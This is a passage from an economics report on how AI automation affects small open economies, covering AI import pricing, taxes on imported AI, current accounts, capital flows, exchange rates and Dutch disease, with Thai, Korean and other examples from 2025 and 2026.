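When firms stop employing bookkeepers, fewer people learn bookkeeping, and those who remain get out of practice. In a two-period version of Levy Yeyati's model, this makes hiring people more expensive by the time contracts come up for renewal. In the earlier example, people would have charged 100 and the agent cost 55. If a shortage of trained staff raises the human price to 150, the supplier's price rises to 80, even though its own costs haven't changed.

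Firms in the model expect the later price increase but adopt agents anyway. Each firm is too small to affect how many trained bookkeepers the country has, so keeping a few on the payroll would cost it money and mostly protect its competitors. If suppliers have to compete for customers at the start, introductory discounts can offset part of the increase.

The damage may not show up in trade statistics. Firms in the model spend a fixed share of revenue on agents, so when the price rises from 55 to 80, they buy 31 percent less agent work and the import bill stays the same.

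A rival supplier limits the price increase. If another company offers the same work for 60, including the cost of switching, the first can't charge 80, however few bookkeepers are left. Rules that make it easy to move data and workflows between suppliers therefore protect buyers even after the skills are gone. But competition among AI companies worldwide doesn't guarantee competition in Thailand. Athey and Scott Morton note that some companies may not adapt their products to a small market.

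In Levy Yeyati's model, once wages are at the floor, more use of agents in local services lowers national income even if competition makes suppliers charge only what the agents cost them. Low prices mainly help consumption.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be a small country's most useful alternative to foreign AI suppliers. Suppose a Thai data center can do the bookkeeping work for 20 with such a model, spending 12 on imported chips and 8 on local electricity and staff. Then 12 leaves the country instead of 55. Firms that stay with the foreign supplier also benefit, because it can't charge much more than 20. It can charge more for work that only the newest closed models do well, and a country that relies on those models also depends on a foreign government continuing to allow access. Running the model in Thailand doesn't bring back the bookkeepers' jobs, because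 the 8 goes to the power company and the data center's staff.

### Who pays a tax on imported AI

A tax on AI purchases falls on whoever is least able to avoid it. In the first contract, the human cost was 100, the supplier's cost was 10 and the price was 55. If the government adds a 20 percent tax, the supplier has to lower its price to 46.7 to stay attractive, and the buyer pays 56 including tax. The government collects 9.3, of which 8.3 comes out of the supplier's profit. If competition had already pushed the price down to 10, the supplier would have no profit to give up, and the buyer would pay the whole tax. A tax on imported AI therefore works best when a country has failed to get suppliers to compete. This calculation leaves out any change in wages or in the amount of AI that firms buy.

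The evidence from existing taxes is less encouraging. Several countries tax the revenue of foreign digital companies, for example from online advertising. Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026) found in *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, that countries with such taxes import fewer digital services, which suggests that buyers bear much of the cost. The taxed services are different from AI agents, so the result may not apply to AI agents.

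Hebous and colleagues prefer value-added tax (VAT), which applies to what people in a country consume, wherever it was made. VAT can replace some of the tax revenue lost when wages fall, but it wouldn't discourage a business from buying foreign AI agents, because businesses can generally reclaim the VAT on what they buy.

Withholding taxes, which the buyer deducts from its payment to the foreign seller, would directly affect the Bangkok bookkeeping firm, though tax treaties often limit them. In a report published by the International Chamber of Commerce, Oxford Economics estimated that withholding taxes on imported services would raise about $7 billion but leave developing countries with a net fiscal loss of $241 million a year, because of lower trade, investment and growth. The chamber represents companies that would pay such taxes. The estimated loss is also small compared with the $7 billion,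 so assuming slightly less harm to growth would turn it into a gain.

Import duties are another possibility. World Trade Organization members agreed for years not to charge duties on electronic transmissions. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that this moratorium has lapsed and that members made no decision about it. ISID (2026), an Indian research institute, opposes making the moratorium permanent because it would deprive importing countries of tax revenue from AI. It adds that nobody has settled which products the moratorium covers.

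Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, call for more research on taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes, with a surcharge at the point of sale. A fixed charge per token would need constant adjustment. A charge set at 1 percent of the price of GPT-3.5-level output in 2022 would have been about 280 percent of the price two years later. A percentage of the price avoids this problem but raises less money as prices fall. Governments would also have to define what they are taxing. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks how anyone would identify a single token.

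A tax could also aim only to treat agents and people alike. If workers pay 20 percent tax on their wages, the equivalent tax on agents would be 25 percent, because a worker who wants to take home 80 has to charge 100, which is 25 percent more. Levy Yeyati derives this rule but does not recommend a rate, since the right one also depends on who ends up paying the tax and how much the country values keeping its bookkeepers.

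## Trade balances and capital flows

An automating country is more likely to run a current account deficit in its early years. Its current account equals its saving minus its investment, and it has to build its machines before they can earn anything. Countries that buy its AI services have to pay for them with exports or borrow the money, but that doesn't mean the automating country will sell more to the rest of the world than it buys every year.

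### Why the deficit comes first

If a company spends $1 billion on a data center, including $600 million on imported chips and servers, imports rise by $600 million. The other $400 million pays builders and electricians at home. If they would otherwise have been working elsewhere, the country now produces less of something else and must export less or import more. Unless domestic saving rises, the current account worsens by the full $1 billion. The center may earn $150 million a year, but only once it is running. People who expect AI to make them richer may also start spending early, which lowers saving and widens the deficit further.

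Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, used American data from 1993 to 2019 to compare progress built into new equipment, which firms benefit from only after buying the equipment, with general gains in productivity. After a typical advance in equipment, investment rose by about 2 percent within a year and output rose gradually by about half a percent. The current account deficit widened by about 0.2 percent of GDP for several quarters and then slowly shrank. General productivity gains had no significant effect on the current account.

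The three Federal Reserve economists think the AI boom has so far been mostly an advance in equipment. They estimate that American businesses import about 90 percent of the high-tech equipment they invest in, mainly from East Asia. This estimate is a little high because some of those imports are re-exported.

In the third quarter of 2025, the largest American technology companies spent more on capital than they earned from operations for the first time, according to the New York Fed's *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026). They have to cover the difference with cash reserves or money from outside investors, some of them foreign.

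### When savers can invest in the other region's robots

If the automating country runs a deficit, other countries have to lend to it. Alonso and colleagues modeled a case where part of the money comes from a poorer region. They used the simplest version of their model and set *σ* at 3, so that firms readily replace workers with robots, and they assumed that robots become twice as productive over four years. They then compared an open capital account, which lets savers buy foreign assets, with a closed one.

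With open capital accounts, firms in the rich region want to borrow to buy the better robots, and interest rates rise in both regions. Existing machines stay in the poor region, but when a sewing machine there wears out, its owner buys foreign assets instead of replacing it. The poor region then uses fewer of its own goods for investment and exports the difference, so it runs a current account surplus while its economy shrinks.

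To give a sense of scale, the table below uses the model's parameters to compare two interest rates for a poor region. The region starts with an output of 100, has too few robots to matter and keeps the same total wealth. The figures come from solving the production function for each case.

| | Interest rate of 4 percent | Interest rate of 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Capital inside the region | 389 | 331 |
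| Output | 100 | 94.5 |
| Wages | 65 | 61.4 |
| Owners' income, at home and abroad, after replacing worn-out capital | 15.6 | 19.4 |
| Total income of residents | 80.6 | 80.9 |

Output and wages fall by 5.5 percent, but the region's total income rises slightly because its owners now earn 5 percent on their wealth on both sides of the border.

In the full model, interest rates rise and later return to about 4 percent. Consumption drops in both regions at first because people save to pay for robots, but the drop is larger and lasts longer in the poor region. Wages also fall in both regions and recover later in the poor one. Eventually the poor region rebuilds its capital while still owning its foreign assets, and the interest on those assets lets it spend more than it produces.

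The long-run gain is large because savers in both regions earn the same interest rate. In the model, this makes consumption grow at the same pace in both regions after the initial drop, even though the poor region's output ends up only 0.15 percent higher than before.

With closed accounts, the poor region avoids nearly all of this. Its interest rate barely moves, its capital stays at home and there is no slump. But it also loses almost all of the long-run gain in consumption, since its own firms have little use for better robots. The rich region is little affected. Its interest rate peaks only slightly higher without the poor region's savings, which are small next to its own.

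If *σ* is 1, savings have no reason to move, because better robots benefit both regions equally.

### Should a poor country keep its savings at home?

Alonso and colleagues model each region as a single household that earns all the wages and owns all the capital. When interest rates rise, the household's wages fall but it earns more on its savings. In a real country, a garment worker without savings takes the pay cut, while a family with a brokerage account collects the foreign income. In the model, labor's share of the poor region's output hardly changes, but labor's share of its national income falls substantially.

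Capital controls, which are legal limits on moving money across borders, would therefore protect workers at the expense of savers. A government might want to impose them during the slump and lift them afterward, but the high returns that draw savings abroad are also the reason to own foreign robots, and most of those returns are gone by the time it is safe to lift the controls.

A government could instead let savings leave and tax the foreign income to support wages. Or it could restrict private outflows and buy foreign shares itself through a publicly owned fund. The slump happens because owners don't replace machines at home, so the fund would avoid it only if its money came from reduced consumption, for example through a sales tax or mining royalties that the state would otherwise have spent. Reducing consumption is hard in a country where many people can barely afford food.

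### Living on foreign machines

Once the machines are running, their profits go to the owners, wherever they live. Suppose Thailand's economy isn't growing, its GDP is 100, and machines worth 150 earn 4 percent a year. The table shows two possibilities.

| | Thai savers own the machines, which are in Korea | Korean companies own the machines, which are in Thailand |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 100 |
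| Net income from abroad | +6 | −6 |
| National income | 106 | 94 |
| Trade balance | −6 | +6 |
| Current account | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, Thailand can import 6 more than it exports every year without going into debt. Korea has the trade surplus that people expect of an automated economy, but needs it to pay its Thai shareholders. In the second case, Thailand has the trade surplus and is 11 percent poorer.

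Growth reduces the trade deficit that a country can sustain. If Thailand's economy grows by 2 percent a year, its foreign assets have to grow by 3 a year to keep up, which leaves only 3 of the 6 to spend on imports. In general, the lasting trade deficit is

*(return on foreign assets − growth rate) × foreign assets*

If the economy grows as fast as its assets earn, nothing is left over.

The United States has been moving toward the position of Korea in the first case. In the overview chapter of the International Monetary Fund's yearly report on external balances, Allen, Caruso Bloeck and colleagues (2026) note that Americans used to own more foreign shares and businesses than foreigners owned in the United States. The reverse is now true, because foreigners have bought many American shares and those shares have outperformed others. America's net income from foreign investments has dropped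 to about zero. Much of the foreign money that arrived in 2025 went into shares, which fits the AI boom, so part of any AI profits will count as other countries' national income.

These claims are also risky. Allen and colleagues point out that both rich and poorer countries now hold so much American stock that they are increasingly exposed to its price. A country that plans to live on dividends from AI companies would lose much of its income if those companies did badly.

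### Who ran surpluses in 2025 and 2026

The sum of all countries' surpluses and deficits rose from 2.8 percent of world GDP in 2019 to 3.7 percent in 2025, according to *Global Imbalances Reconsidered* (Liang and Gallagher, 2026). The peak was 5.5 percent in 2006. China accounts for most of the latest increase. Its surplus grew by about $300 billion in 2025, the largest widening by any country since at least 2000. Taiwan's grew by $47 billion, Japan's by $24 billion and South Korea's by $23 billion. The American deficit, still the largest in the world, shrank by $69 billion, according to the IMF's *Rising Global Imbalances Underscore Need to Confront Domestic Distortions* (2026).

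China buys more than half of the world's new industrial robots, but Allen and colleagues trace the recent growth of its surplus mainly to falling investment, which began with the housing slump and spread to factories and infrastructure in late 2025. Chinese households also save a great deal because the country has weak social insurance. Robots may help explain which goods China exports, but the surplus would be much smaller if the country spent more at home.

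In the first half of 2026, China's surplus was $378 billion, or 3.7 percent of its GDP, according to Caixin's *外汇局报告：需持续关注AI相关投资贸易对全球经贸格局的影响* (2026). China's foreign exchange regulator, quoted in the same article, called AI-related products the leading force behind the growth of world trade.

Taiwan and South Korea sell many of those products. Fiori and colleagues found that when equipment improves in the United States, output in both economies rises by more than their overall trade with America would lead one to expect. Mexico, which assembles parts for American manufacturers, benefits about as much, while Canada benefits less. The AI boom has already shifted some American imports from China to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. None of these suppliers is a non-automated economy. A poor country that makes no chips, servers or parts for them earns little from this trade.

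The flow of savings out of poor countries that Alonso and colleagues describe has not appeared so far. Real interest rates have risen around the world since 2023, partly because of American government borrowing and technology investment, which is consistent with their account. But net capital flows into emerging markets other than China grew in 2025. Portfolio inflows dropped in March 2026 when war broke out in the Middle East, which was unrelated to automation.

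### How much of the American deficit comes from AI

The American current account deficit rose from 2.1 percent of GDP in 2019 to 4 percent in 2024, then eased to 3.6 percent in 2025, according to Brookings' *The Return of Global Imbalances*. The underlying paper, by Milesi-Ferretti (2026), attributes the widening mainly to the fast recovery of American demand after the pandemic, a slow recovery in the countries that buy American exports, and higher interest rates. The AI boom contributed to the strong demand, as did pandemic aid and large government deficits.

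Imports of AI equipment are big enough to suggest a larger role. *The AI boom is singlehandedly carrying the U.S. import market* (Fortune, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve study that found these imports had added $200 billion to the trade deficit. In the first half of 2026, computer imports were $95.4 billion higher than a year earlier, according to *美6月贸易逆差意外收窄 AI推高技术进口* (CFi.CN, 2026).

Yet the New York Fed concluded in October 2026 that the boom had not materially widened the current account deficit (EconoTimes, *New York Fed says AI boom has yet to widen US current account deficit*, 2026). That conclusion is consistent with the $200 billion figure, which counts only one group of imports. Total American investment averaged 21.5 percent of GDP from 2023 to early 2026. Allen and colleagues found that technology investment rose in 2025 while total investment fell, so companies were building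 data centers and investing less in other things. If the boom had added to total investment, as the $1 billion data center in the example does, the deficit would have grown.

Fiori and colleagues also estimate a small effect, with the deficit widening by 0.2 percent of GDP, compared with a total deficit of 3.6 percent. But they warn that the AI boom may last longer than earlier ones, and that continuing it is becoming more expensive because computer and chip prices have started to rise after decades of decline.

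Government borrowing has so far affected the US current account more than AI has. Public saving in the United States has averaged about −0.8 percent of world GDP since 2022, compared with zero from 2000 to 2006, when the country also had large current account deficits. Allen and colleagues call the public sector the main driver of the current account. Liang and Gallagher object that this leaves out the role of the dollar. The United States can pay for imports by selling its own currency and securities, which the rest of the world wants to hold, and other countries can save as much as they do partly because Americans buy their exports. If they are right, another automating country might find it much harder to finance a boom with foreign money.

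Tariffs have mostly changed the timing and sources of imports. Allen and colleagues find no clear relationship between trade barriers and overall current accounts in four decades of data. American firms rushed to import goods before the April 2025 tariff announcement, which distorts comparisons with that year. The combined deficit in goods and services for January to July 2026 was 29.6 percent smaller than a year earlier, according to the Census Bureau's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (2026). But the goods deficit was larger than before the 2024 election, according to Chinn's *Trade Deficit Upside Surprise by $18bn* (2026). Tariff revenue raised public saving, which helped narrow the current account deficit in 2025.

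Energy prices have affected trade balances in different ways. Oil was cheap in 2025, so oil exporters' surpluses shrank. The war in the Middle East then closed the Strait of Hormuz and disrupted supplies. Higher oil prices hurt importing countries but can help the American balance, because the United States now exports slightly more oil than it imports. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, described the world economy as a "tug of war" between the energy shock and demand for AI, according to Xinhua's *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies* (2026).

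The imports that widen the American trade deficit vary from month to month. In July 2026, the deficit grew by $17.4 billion, and imports of computers, computer accessories and semiconductors grew by $14.7 billion. In August, imports of capital goods rose by another 4 percent, but imports of industrial supplies, which include oil, rose by 16.6 percent, according to CFi.CN's *美国8月贸易逆差激增 AI进口推高经济压力* (2026). Demand for AI equipment may therefore explain more of the July increase than of the August one.

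### When politics gets in the way of capital

The only barrier to capital discussed so far in this section is one that the poor country chooses. Rivalry between governments can also block investment, for instance through export bans on chips or screening of foreign investors. Toledo and Montes-Rojas (2026), who also worked on the informality model, study this in *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation*, using a model in which countries import equipment for AI. The model measures the political distance between governments on a scale from 0 to 1, and holding foreign assets becomes more expensive as that distance grows. They put the current distance between the United States and emerging markets at about 0.3.

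The table shows the estimated percentage of lifetime consumption that each group of countries loses from this when AI replaces workers. A connector is a third country on good terms with both sides, such as Mexico.

| Political distance | AI-leading economy | AI-lagging economy | Connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.21 | −1.35 | +0.51 |
| 0.5 | −0.57 | −2.92 | +0.72 |
| 0.9 | −1.86 | −6.48 | +0.08 |

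At a distance of 0.3, the lagging economy loses more than six times as much as the leading one. Its firms can borrow only up to half the value of their capital, compared with three-quarters in the leading economy, so they cut investment and hiring sooner when foreign borrowing gets expensive. Connectors gain by passing capital between the two sides, but they lose access too if relations get bad enough.

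The numbers deserve little weight. The larger losses for lagging economies follow from the differences that Toledo and Montes-Rojas assumed. When they gave both economies the same borrowing limits and the same reliance on AI, the losses were identical. The steep growth in losses is harder to explain. Their formula for the cost of holding foreign assets is

*κ = 0.0102 × (1 + 0.0513 × G)*

where *G* is political distance. Raising *G* from 0.3 to 0.9 increases this cost by only 3 percent, but the paper describes the increase as nearly fourfold and uses it to explain why losses grow so quickly. The same formula gives connectors a cost advantage of about 1.4 percent, which the paper puts at roughly 40 percent.

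The fragmentation model is still useful as a contrast to the one by Alonso and colleagues, because the two predict capital flows in opposite directions. In the Alonso model, the poor region lends to the rich one, so a barrier to capital flows keeps the poor region's factories running. In the fragmentation model, the lagging economy needs foreign money and equipment to catch up, so a barrier deprives its firms of both. The inflows into emerging markets in 2025 fit the fragmentation model better. A country that limits outflows today might therefore gain little, and it could deter the foreign investors it still depends on.

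## Exchange rates

A country whose people are slower than foreign machines at everything can still export if its labor is cheap enough, and a falling currency is the quickest way to make it cheap. In the garment and software example, an hour of human work had to cost between 1/100 and 1/4 as much as a machine-hour. Suppose a machine-hour rents for $40 in the automated economy and people in the non-automated economy earn 200 crowns an hour. Their labor has to cost between $0.40 and $10 an hour, so a dollar has to trade for between 20 and 500 crowns.

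If a dollar bought 10 crowns, a handmade garment would cost $80 and a machine-made one $40. Software written by people would cost $200, and software written by machines $4. Foreigners would buy nothing from the country, while its residents would need dollars to import both goods, so the crown would fall. Once a dollar costs more than 20 crowns, the country starts exporting garments. With the demand and workforces of the earlier example, the rate settles at 100 crowns to the dollar, and a garment sells for 800 crowns, or $8.

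Machines then become able to sew a garment in 0.04 hours, at a cost of $1.60. If the crown falls to 500 per dollar, 800 crowns is also worth $1.60, so garment workers can keep their jobs at 200 crowns an hour. But a $4 unit of software now costs them 2,000 crowns instead of 400, so an hour of work buys 0.1 units instead of 0.5. The fall in the crown cuts everyone's real pay at once, without anyone renegotiating a contract.

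### What stops the adjustment

Some countries can't rely on a falling currency because they use the US dollar, as Ecuador and El Salvador do, or fix their exchange rate to it. If the crown stayed at 100 per dollar, hourly wages would have to drop from 200 crowns to 40 to have the same effect. Few workers accept such a cut while their rent and loan payments stay the same, so the factories would probably close first.

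Debts in dollars make a falling currency dangerous. If the crown falls from 100 to 500 per dollar, a bus company that owes $1 million needs 500 million crowns to repay it instead of 100 million, and its passengers still pay in crowns. The same fall would raise a national foreign debt from 20 percent of GDP to 100 percent. A government in this position may defend its currency even though its exporters need a weaker one.

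A weaker currency also achieves nothing if wages rise along with import prices. If garment workers demanded 1,000 crowns an hour to keep up with the price of software, their labor would again cost $2, as it did before machines could sew. Levy Yeyati's wage floor has this effect because it is fixed in terms of tradable goods.

Imported AI is a newer obstacle to using a weaker currency to become more competitive. In the model by Toledo and Montes-Rojas, companies pay for AI equipment at world prices, so a fall in the currency raises their costs in local currency and feeds into inflation. If a firm spends half its budget on foreign AI and half on local wages, a 10 percent fall in the currency lowers its dollar costs by only 5 percent.

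### The Balassa-Samuelson effect

Béla Balassa and Paul Samuelson argued that when a country becomes more productive at making tradables, its price level rises relative to other countries'. Kikuchi (2026), in *Balassa–Samuelson in the Long Run*, derives this effect from a model in which labor is the only input.

In that model, a product's price is the hourly wage divided by output per hour. Chips cost the same in Korea and Thailand. If Korean workers make 20 percent more chips per hour than Thai workers, their wages must be 20 percent higher. Korean barbers could work in a chip factory, so barbershops have to match those wages. If barbers are equally fast in both countries, a haircut costs 20 percent more in Korea.

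Let *a_T* be Korea's productivity in tradables divided by Thailand's, *a_N* the same ratio for non-tradables, and *n* the share of spending that goes to non-tradables. The ratio of wages is *a_T*, and the ratio of non-tradable prices is *a_T / a_N*. Tradables cost the same in both countries, so

*real exchange rate = (a_T / a_N)^n*

The table shows three cases in which non-tradables make up 60 percent of spending and the two countries start out identical.

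| Korea's lead | Korean wages | Korean price of non-tradables | Real exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent in tradables only | +20% | +20% | +11.6% |
| 20 percent in non-tradables only | 0% | −16.7% | −10.4% |
| 20 percent in both | +20% | 0% | 0% |

A productivity lead in tradables causes a real appreciation of about 12 percent, and the same lead in non-tradables causes a real depreciation of roughly the same size. An equal lead in both sectors makes a country richer without raising its relative price level.

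The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. In data on 33 countries, Kikuchi found that the result depends on the benchmark country. Measured against Germany from 2000 to 2019, countries whose productivity in tradables grew 10 percent faster, relative to non-tradables, had real appreciations of about 4 percent. Measured against the United States from 1970 to 2021, they had depreciations of 1.5 percent. Anything unusual in the benchmark country distorts every comparison, so Kikuchi compared countries with one another within the same year and consistently found the expected appreciation. But when Kikuchi put the measured productivity into standard trade models, the predicted changes in real exchange rates were only a fraction of the actual ones, and for several countries they had the wrong sign.

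The models worked well once Kikuchi gave them actual wages, so their weak point is the assumption that wages follow productivity in tradables. Automation could make that assumption less accurate. A chip factory without workers does not compete with barbershops for staff, so its profits raise the price of haircuts only if the owners spend them locally.

Machines may also take over the non-tradable work. In the garment example, a machine-hour costs $40 and a labor-hour costs $2. If a machine can do the work of four bus drivers, an hour of driving costs $10 in the automated economy and $2 in the other. If it can do the work of fifty, the cost in the automated economy drops to $0.80, so driving is cheaper in the richer country.

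### The IMF's forecast of a weaker dollar

In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) predict this kind of reversal. They used a model that the International Monetary Fund maintains for policy analysis. It divides the world economy into regions and each region into three sectors: non-tradables, ordinary tradables, and tradables that AI affects strongly, such as finance, computers and pharmaceuticals.

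In the model, AI raises productivity. The size of the increase in each region and sector depends on exposure, which is the share of workers in occupations that AI can affect, and on preparedness, an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. In the United States, exposure is 67 percent in non-tradables and 43 percent in ordinary tradables, because AI can do more in schools and hospitals than in mines and on farms. In low-income countries, the figures are 47 and 17 percent. Preparedness is 0.77 in the United States and 0.35 in low-income countries.

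Because nobody knows how much AI will raise productivity, Cerutti and colleagues ran a high and a low scenario, in which American productivity rises by 4.3 and 1.5 percent over ten years. The table gives the resulting rise in GDP after ten years.

| | High scenario | Low scenario |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
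| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

If export restrictions or other barriers halved the productivity gains of poorer countries other than China, their GDP would rise by about 1 percentage point less, and the American gain would be more than three times that of low-income countries. Better preparation would shrink the gap but not close it.

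In the high scenario, the dollar and other rich countries' currencies depreciate modestly in real terms over ten years, with the largest falls against poorer countries' currencies. Cerutti and colleagues attribute this to large productivity gains in services such as education and health care, which make non-tradables cheaper in rich countries.

That explanation seems incomplete. The Balassa-Samuelson formula depends on how much more productivity rises in non-tradables than in tradables, compared with the same difference abroad. The paper's figures for exposure, preparedness and industry size imply that American productivity rises by about 4.4 percent in non-tradables and 4.2 percent in tradables as a whole. In low-income countries, the gains are about 1.4 and 0.9 percent. Because the difference is larger there, the formula would leave the dollar almost unchanged against their currencies,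 or slightly stronger.

The depreciation probably results more from the model's assumption that each region makes its own varieties of goods and that foreigners buy more American ones only if the price falls. A country whose output grows faster than its partners' therefore has to sell its exports more cheaply, as the automated economy does in the terms-of-trade examples.

The direction of the forecast also depends on which services cross borders. Conversable Economist's *How AI Boosts International Trade* (2026) cites World Trade Organization simulations in which AI raises productivity most in services that companies can deliver online. Because these services are tradable, the Balassa-Samuelson logic implies that the currencies of countries that sell them should rise. Cerutti and colleagues treat education as non-tradable, but an American tutoring program that teaches children in Manila is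 an export. They also measure exposure to AI by people's jobs, and acknowledge that this could understate the gains to China's factories if AI improves robots. Larger gains in manufacturing would strengthen the currencies of countries that export manufactured goods.

Poorer countries can also have a Balassa-Samuelson reversal. In the model by Montes-Rojas and colleagues, informal firms sell only at home. When they become more productive, their prices fall and the country's real exchange rate depreciates. Wages also fall, because workers produce more per hour but their output sells for less.

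### Why the IMF expects better trade balances

Cerutti and colleagues also predict that the current accounts of rich countries will improve moderately. In their model, investment in AI moves these balances toward deficit, but the weaker currency more than offsets this by making exports cheaper. Fiori and colleagues found the opposite in American data, where advances in equipment widened the deficit.

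Fiori and colleagues measured what happens in the quarters after new equipment becomes available, when firms are still buying it. Cerutti and colleagues report exchange rates after ten years, when much of the equipment is in use. Their study also starts from a general rise in productivity, which had no significant effect on the current account in the American data.

The IMF model spreads the AI shock across the whole world, but the AI construction boom is concentrated in the United States. The model also excludes foreign ownership of companies, so foreigners can't push up the dollar by buying shares in American AI firms. Net foreign purchases of American shares reached $904 billion in the twelve months to May 2026, according to *How AI Is Reshaping FX Markets*, a research note from the Japanese bank MUFG.

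Both results could be right at different times. A country could have a strong currency and a larger deficit while it builds its machines, then a weaker currency and a better balance later. Ngoc Anh (2025) describes a less orderly path, based on the dot-com boom of the 1990s, in which excitement about a technology draws in foreign money and lifts the currency. If the boom ends in a crash, the money leaves and the currency falls before the productivity gains appear in the data. MUFG sees a similar vulnerability in today's dollar, which depends increasingly on investors seeking high returns from AI shares.

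### How one booming export hurts the others

After the Netherlands began exporting large amounts of natural gas, its currency rose and its manufacturers struggled, a pattern economists call Dutch disease. It hurts older exporters through the exchange rate and through competition for workers, since the booming industry and the shops where its employees spend their money can pay higher wages.

In 2026 South Korea experienced the exchange-rate part of Dutch disease, with chip exports instead of gas. A dollar bought 1,549 won at the end of June and 1,353 won three months later. A hypothetical Korean carmaker that sells a car in America for $30,000 would have received 46.5 million won in June and 40.6 million in September. If the car costs 41 million won to make, a profit of 5.5 million won becomes a small loss, even though the dollar price and the cost in won are unchanged.

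The speed of the won's rise made it harder for exporters to adjust. The dollar lost 8.09 percent against the won in July, its sixth-largest monthly fall since 1990 (Jun 2026, *Won rally clouds earnings outlook for automakers, chipmakers*). By October, analysts had cut their profit forecasts for Hyundai Motor, and shipbuilders and cosmetics companies were also under pressure (Jun 2026, *Stronger won fuels fears of earnings misses among Korean exporters*). Chipmakers also receive fewer won for each dollar of sales, but their sales are growing fast enough to make up for it.

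Taiwan depends even more on AI hardware, and its trade surplus reached roughly 20 percent of GDP in the year to June 2026. Its central bank has played down fears of lopsided growth, saying that technology still drives the economy but that exports from traditional industries were recovering (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan's central bank downplays unbalanced economic growth fears*, 2026).

Mining exports can cause Dutch disease in a non-automated economy. Data centers and the power grids that supply them need a lot of copper, and new copper mines usually take five to ten years to develop, so prices can stay high for a long time. MUFG expects the Chilean peso and the Peruvian sol to gain most. A country that exports both copper and clothing could then lose its garment factories, because sewing robots push down the price of clothes while copper exports push up the currency.

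A country can limit the damage by keeping the extra income abroad. If a copper exporter puts its mining taxes into foreign shares, those dollars never enter the local currency market. Private savers can have the same effect without intending to. MUFG said the won and the Taiwan dollar had stayed weak until the summer of 2026 because residents of both economies were investing heavily overseas and foreigners were selling local shares.

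### Currencies in 2025 and 2026

The dollar fell in 2025 and rose in 2026, although the AI boom continued through both years. *Our tariff-era dollar, your problem* (Xu, 2026) reports that the dollar index, which measures the dollar against a basket of other currencies, lost about 9.4 percent in 2025 while the average American tariff rose from 2.4 to 16.8 percent. Standard models predict that tariffs strengthen a currency, because people buy fewer imports and need less foreign money. *Global Trade, Tariff Uncertainty, and the US Dollar* (Kalemli-Özcan, Soylu and Yıldırım, 2026) shows that uncertainty about future tariffs can outweigh this effect, because it makes the currency riskier to hold.

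By December 3, 2026, the index had gained nearly 7 percent for the year but was still about 3 percent below its level at the start of 2025. AsiaOne's *Dollar climbs on Fed rate hike expectations, safe-haven boost* (2026) attributes the gain to persistent inflation and strong economic data, which led investors to expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates.

AI stocks also affected the dollar, and they seemed to help it whether they rose or fell. When they fell sharply in mid-November, the dollar rose because nervous investors wanted a safe asset, according to Reuters' *Dollar steadies as traders take breather from AI wobbles* (2026). Days later the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated its chief executive and AI stocks soared. The dollar rose again, this time on enthusiasm about AI, according to Reuters' *Dollar climbs as renewed AI euphoria fuels Fed hike bets* (2026). Pound Sterling Live ranks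 AI behind interest rates as an influence on the dollar. The two are hard to separate, though. MUFG expects AI-driven shortages of chips and electrical equipment to raise inflation, which pushes up interest rates.

A large trade surplus doesn't guarantee a strong currency, because an export boom strengthens a currency only when someone converts the earnings into it. South Korea was already exporting record amounts in the spring of 2026, yet the won was weaker than 1,500 per dollar from mid-May to early July, according to Jun's *Why won isn't recovering despite record exports* (2026). On December 4 it reached 1,314.60, about 19 percent stronger than its June low. The Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix were expected to convert about $33 billion into won around the end of the year to pay dividends, bonuses and taxes, according to 凤凰网's *韩元兑美元创两年新高 芯片巨头年底换汇成推手* (2026).

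Of the five currencies here, the won has the clearest link to AI. *Korean won hits 18-year high against Japanese yen on booming chip exports* (Lee, 2026) quotes HSBC analysts who warned that the won could suffer if the boom suddenly ended. But this link comes from selling AI hardware and is little evidence of automation inside Korea. The won also rose far too fast for the Balassa-Samuelson effect to explain. Its 14.5 percent gain between June and September would have required Korean productivity in tradables to jump by about 25 percent in three months. Japan ranks fourth in the world for robot density, yet the yen hit a 40-year low in July.

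The Taiwan dollar lost value against the US dollar over the year, even though Taiwan had a record monthly trade surplus of $23.6 billion in September (*Taiwan mit Rekordüberschuss*, 2026). The Taiwan dollar jumped in August after weak American retail sales (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan dollar tops Asian currencies as US dollar drops below NT$32*, 2026). In October it fell so sharply that the central bank offered to intervene (Focus Taiwan, *Central bank mulls forex intervention after Taiwan dollar losses*, 2026).

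India's rupee was down about 4 percent for the year on November 11 (Mehta, 2026, *Rupee hits 93.69, seven-month high on FPI inflows, lower oil prices*). It had recovered further two weeks later, helped by a record $14.28 billion that foreigners put into Indian shares in November, partly by moving money out of AI-linked stocks elsewhere (IANS, 2026, *Rupee touches FY27 high on record foreign inflows, lower oil prices*). Cheaper oil also helped, because India imports most of the oil it uses. These movements don't show whether AI is taking work from Indian software companies.

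The Philippine peso is a natural place to look for such damage because the country sells so much call-center work. It hit a record low of 64.17 per dollar on October 27 (Magsaysay, 2026, *Peso breaches P64 as record-low streak extends*). Economists quoted in Xinhua's *Philippine peso hits fresh record low* (2026) and *Philippine peso logs record low* (2026) blamed American interest rates, expensive oil and geopolitical uncertainty, and did not mention AI. The peso had lost 10 percent since the war in the Middle East began on February 28, so any loss of call-center contracts would be hard to distinguish from the effect of expensive fuel imports.

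## Migration pressure

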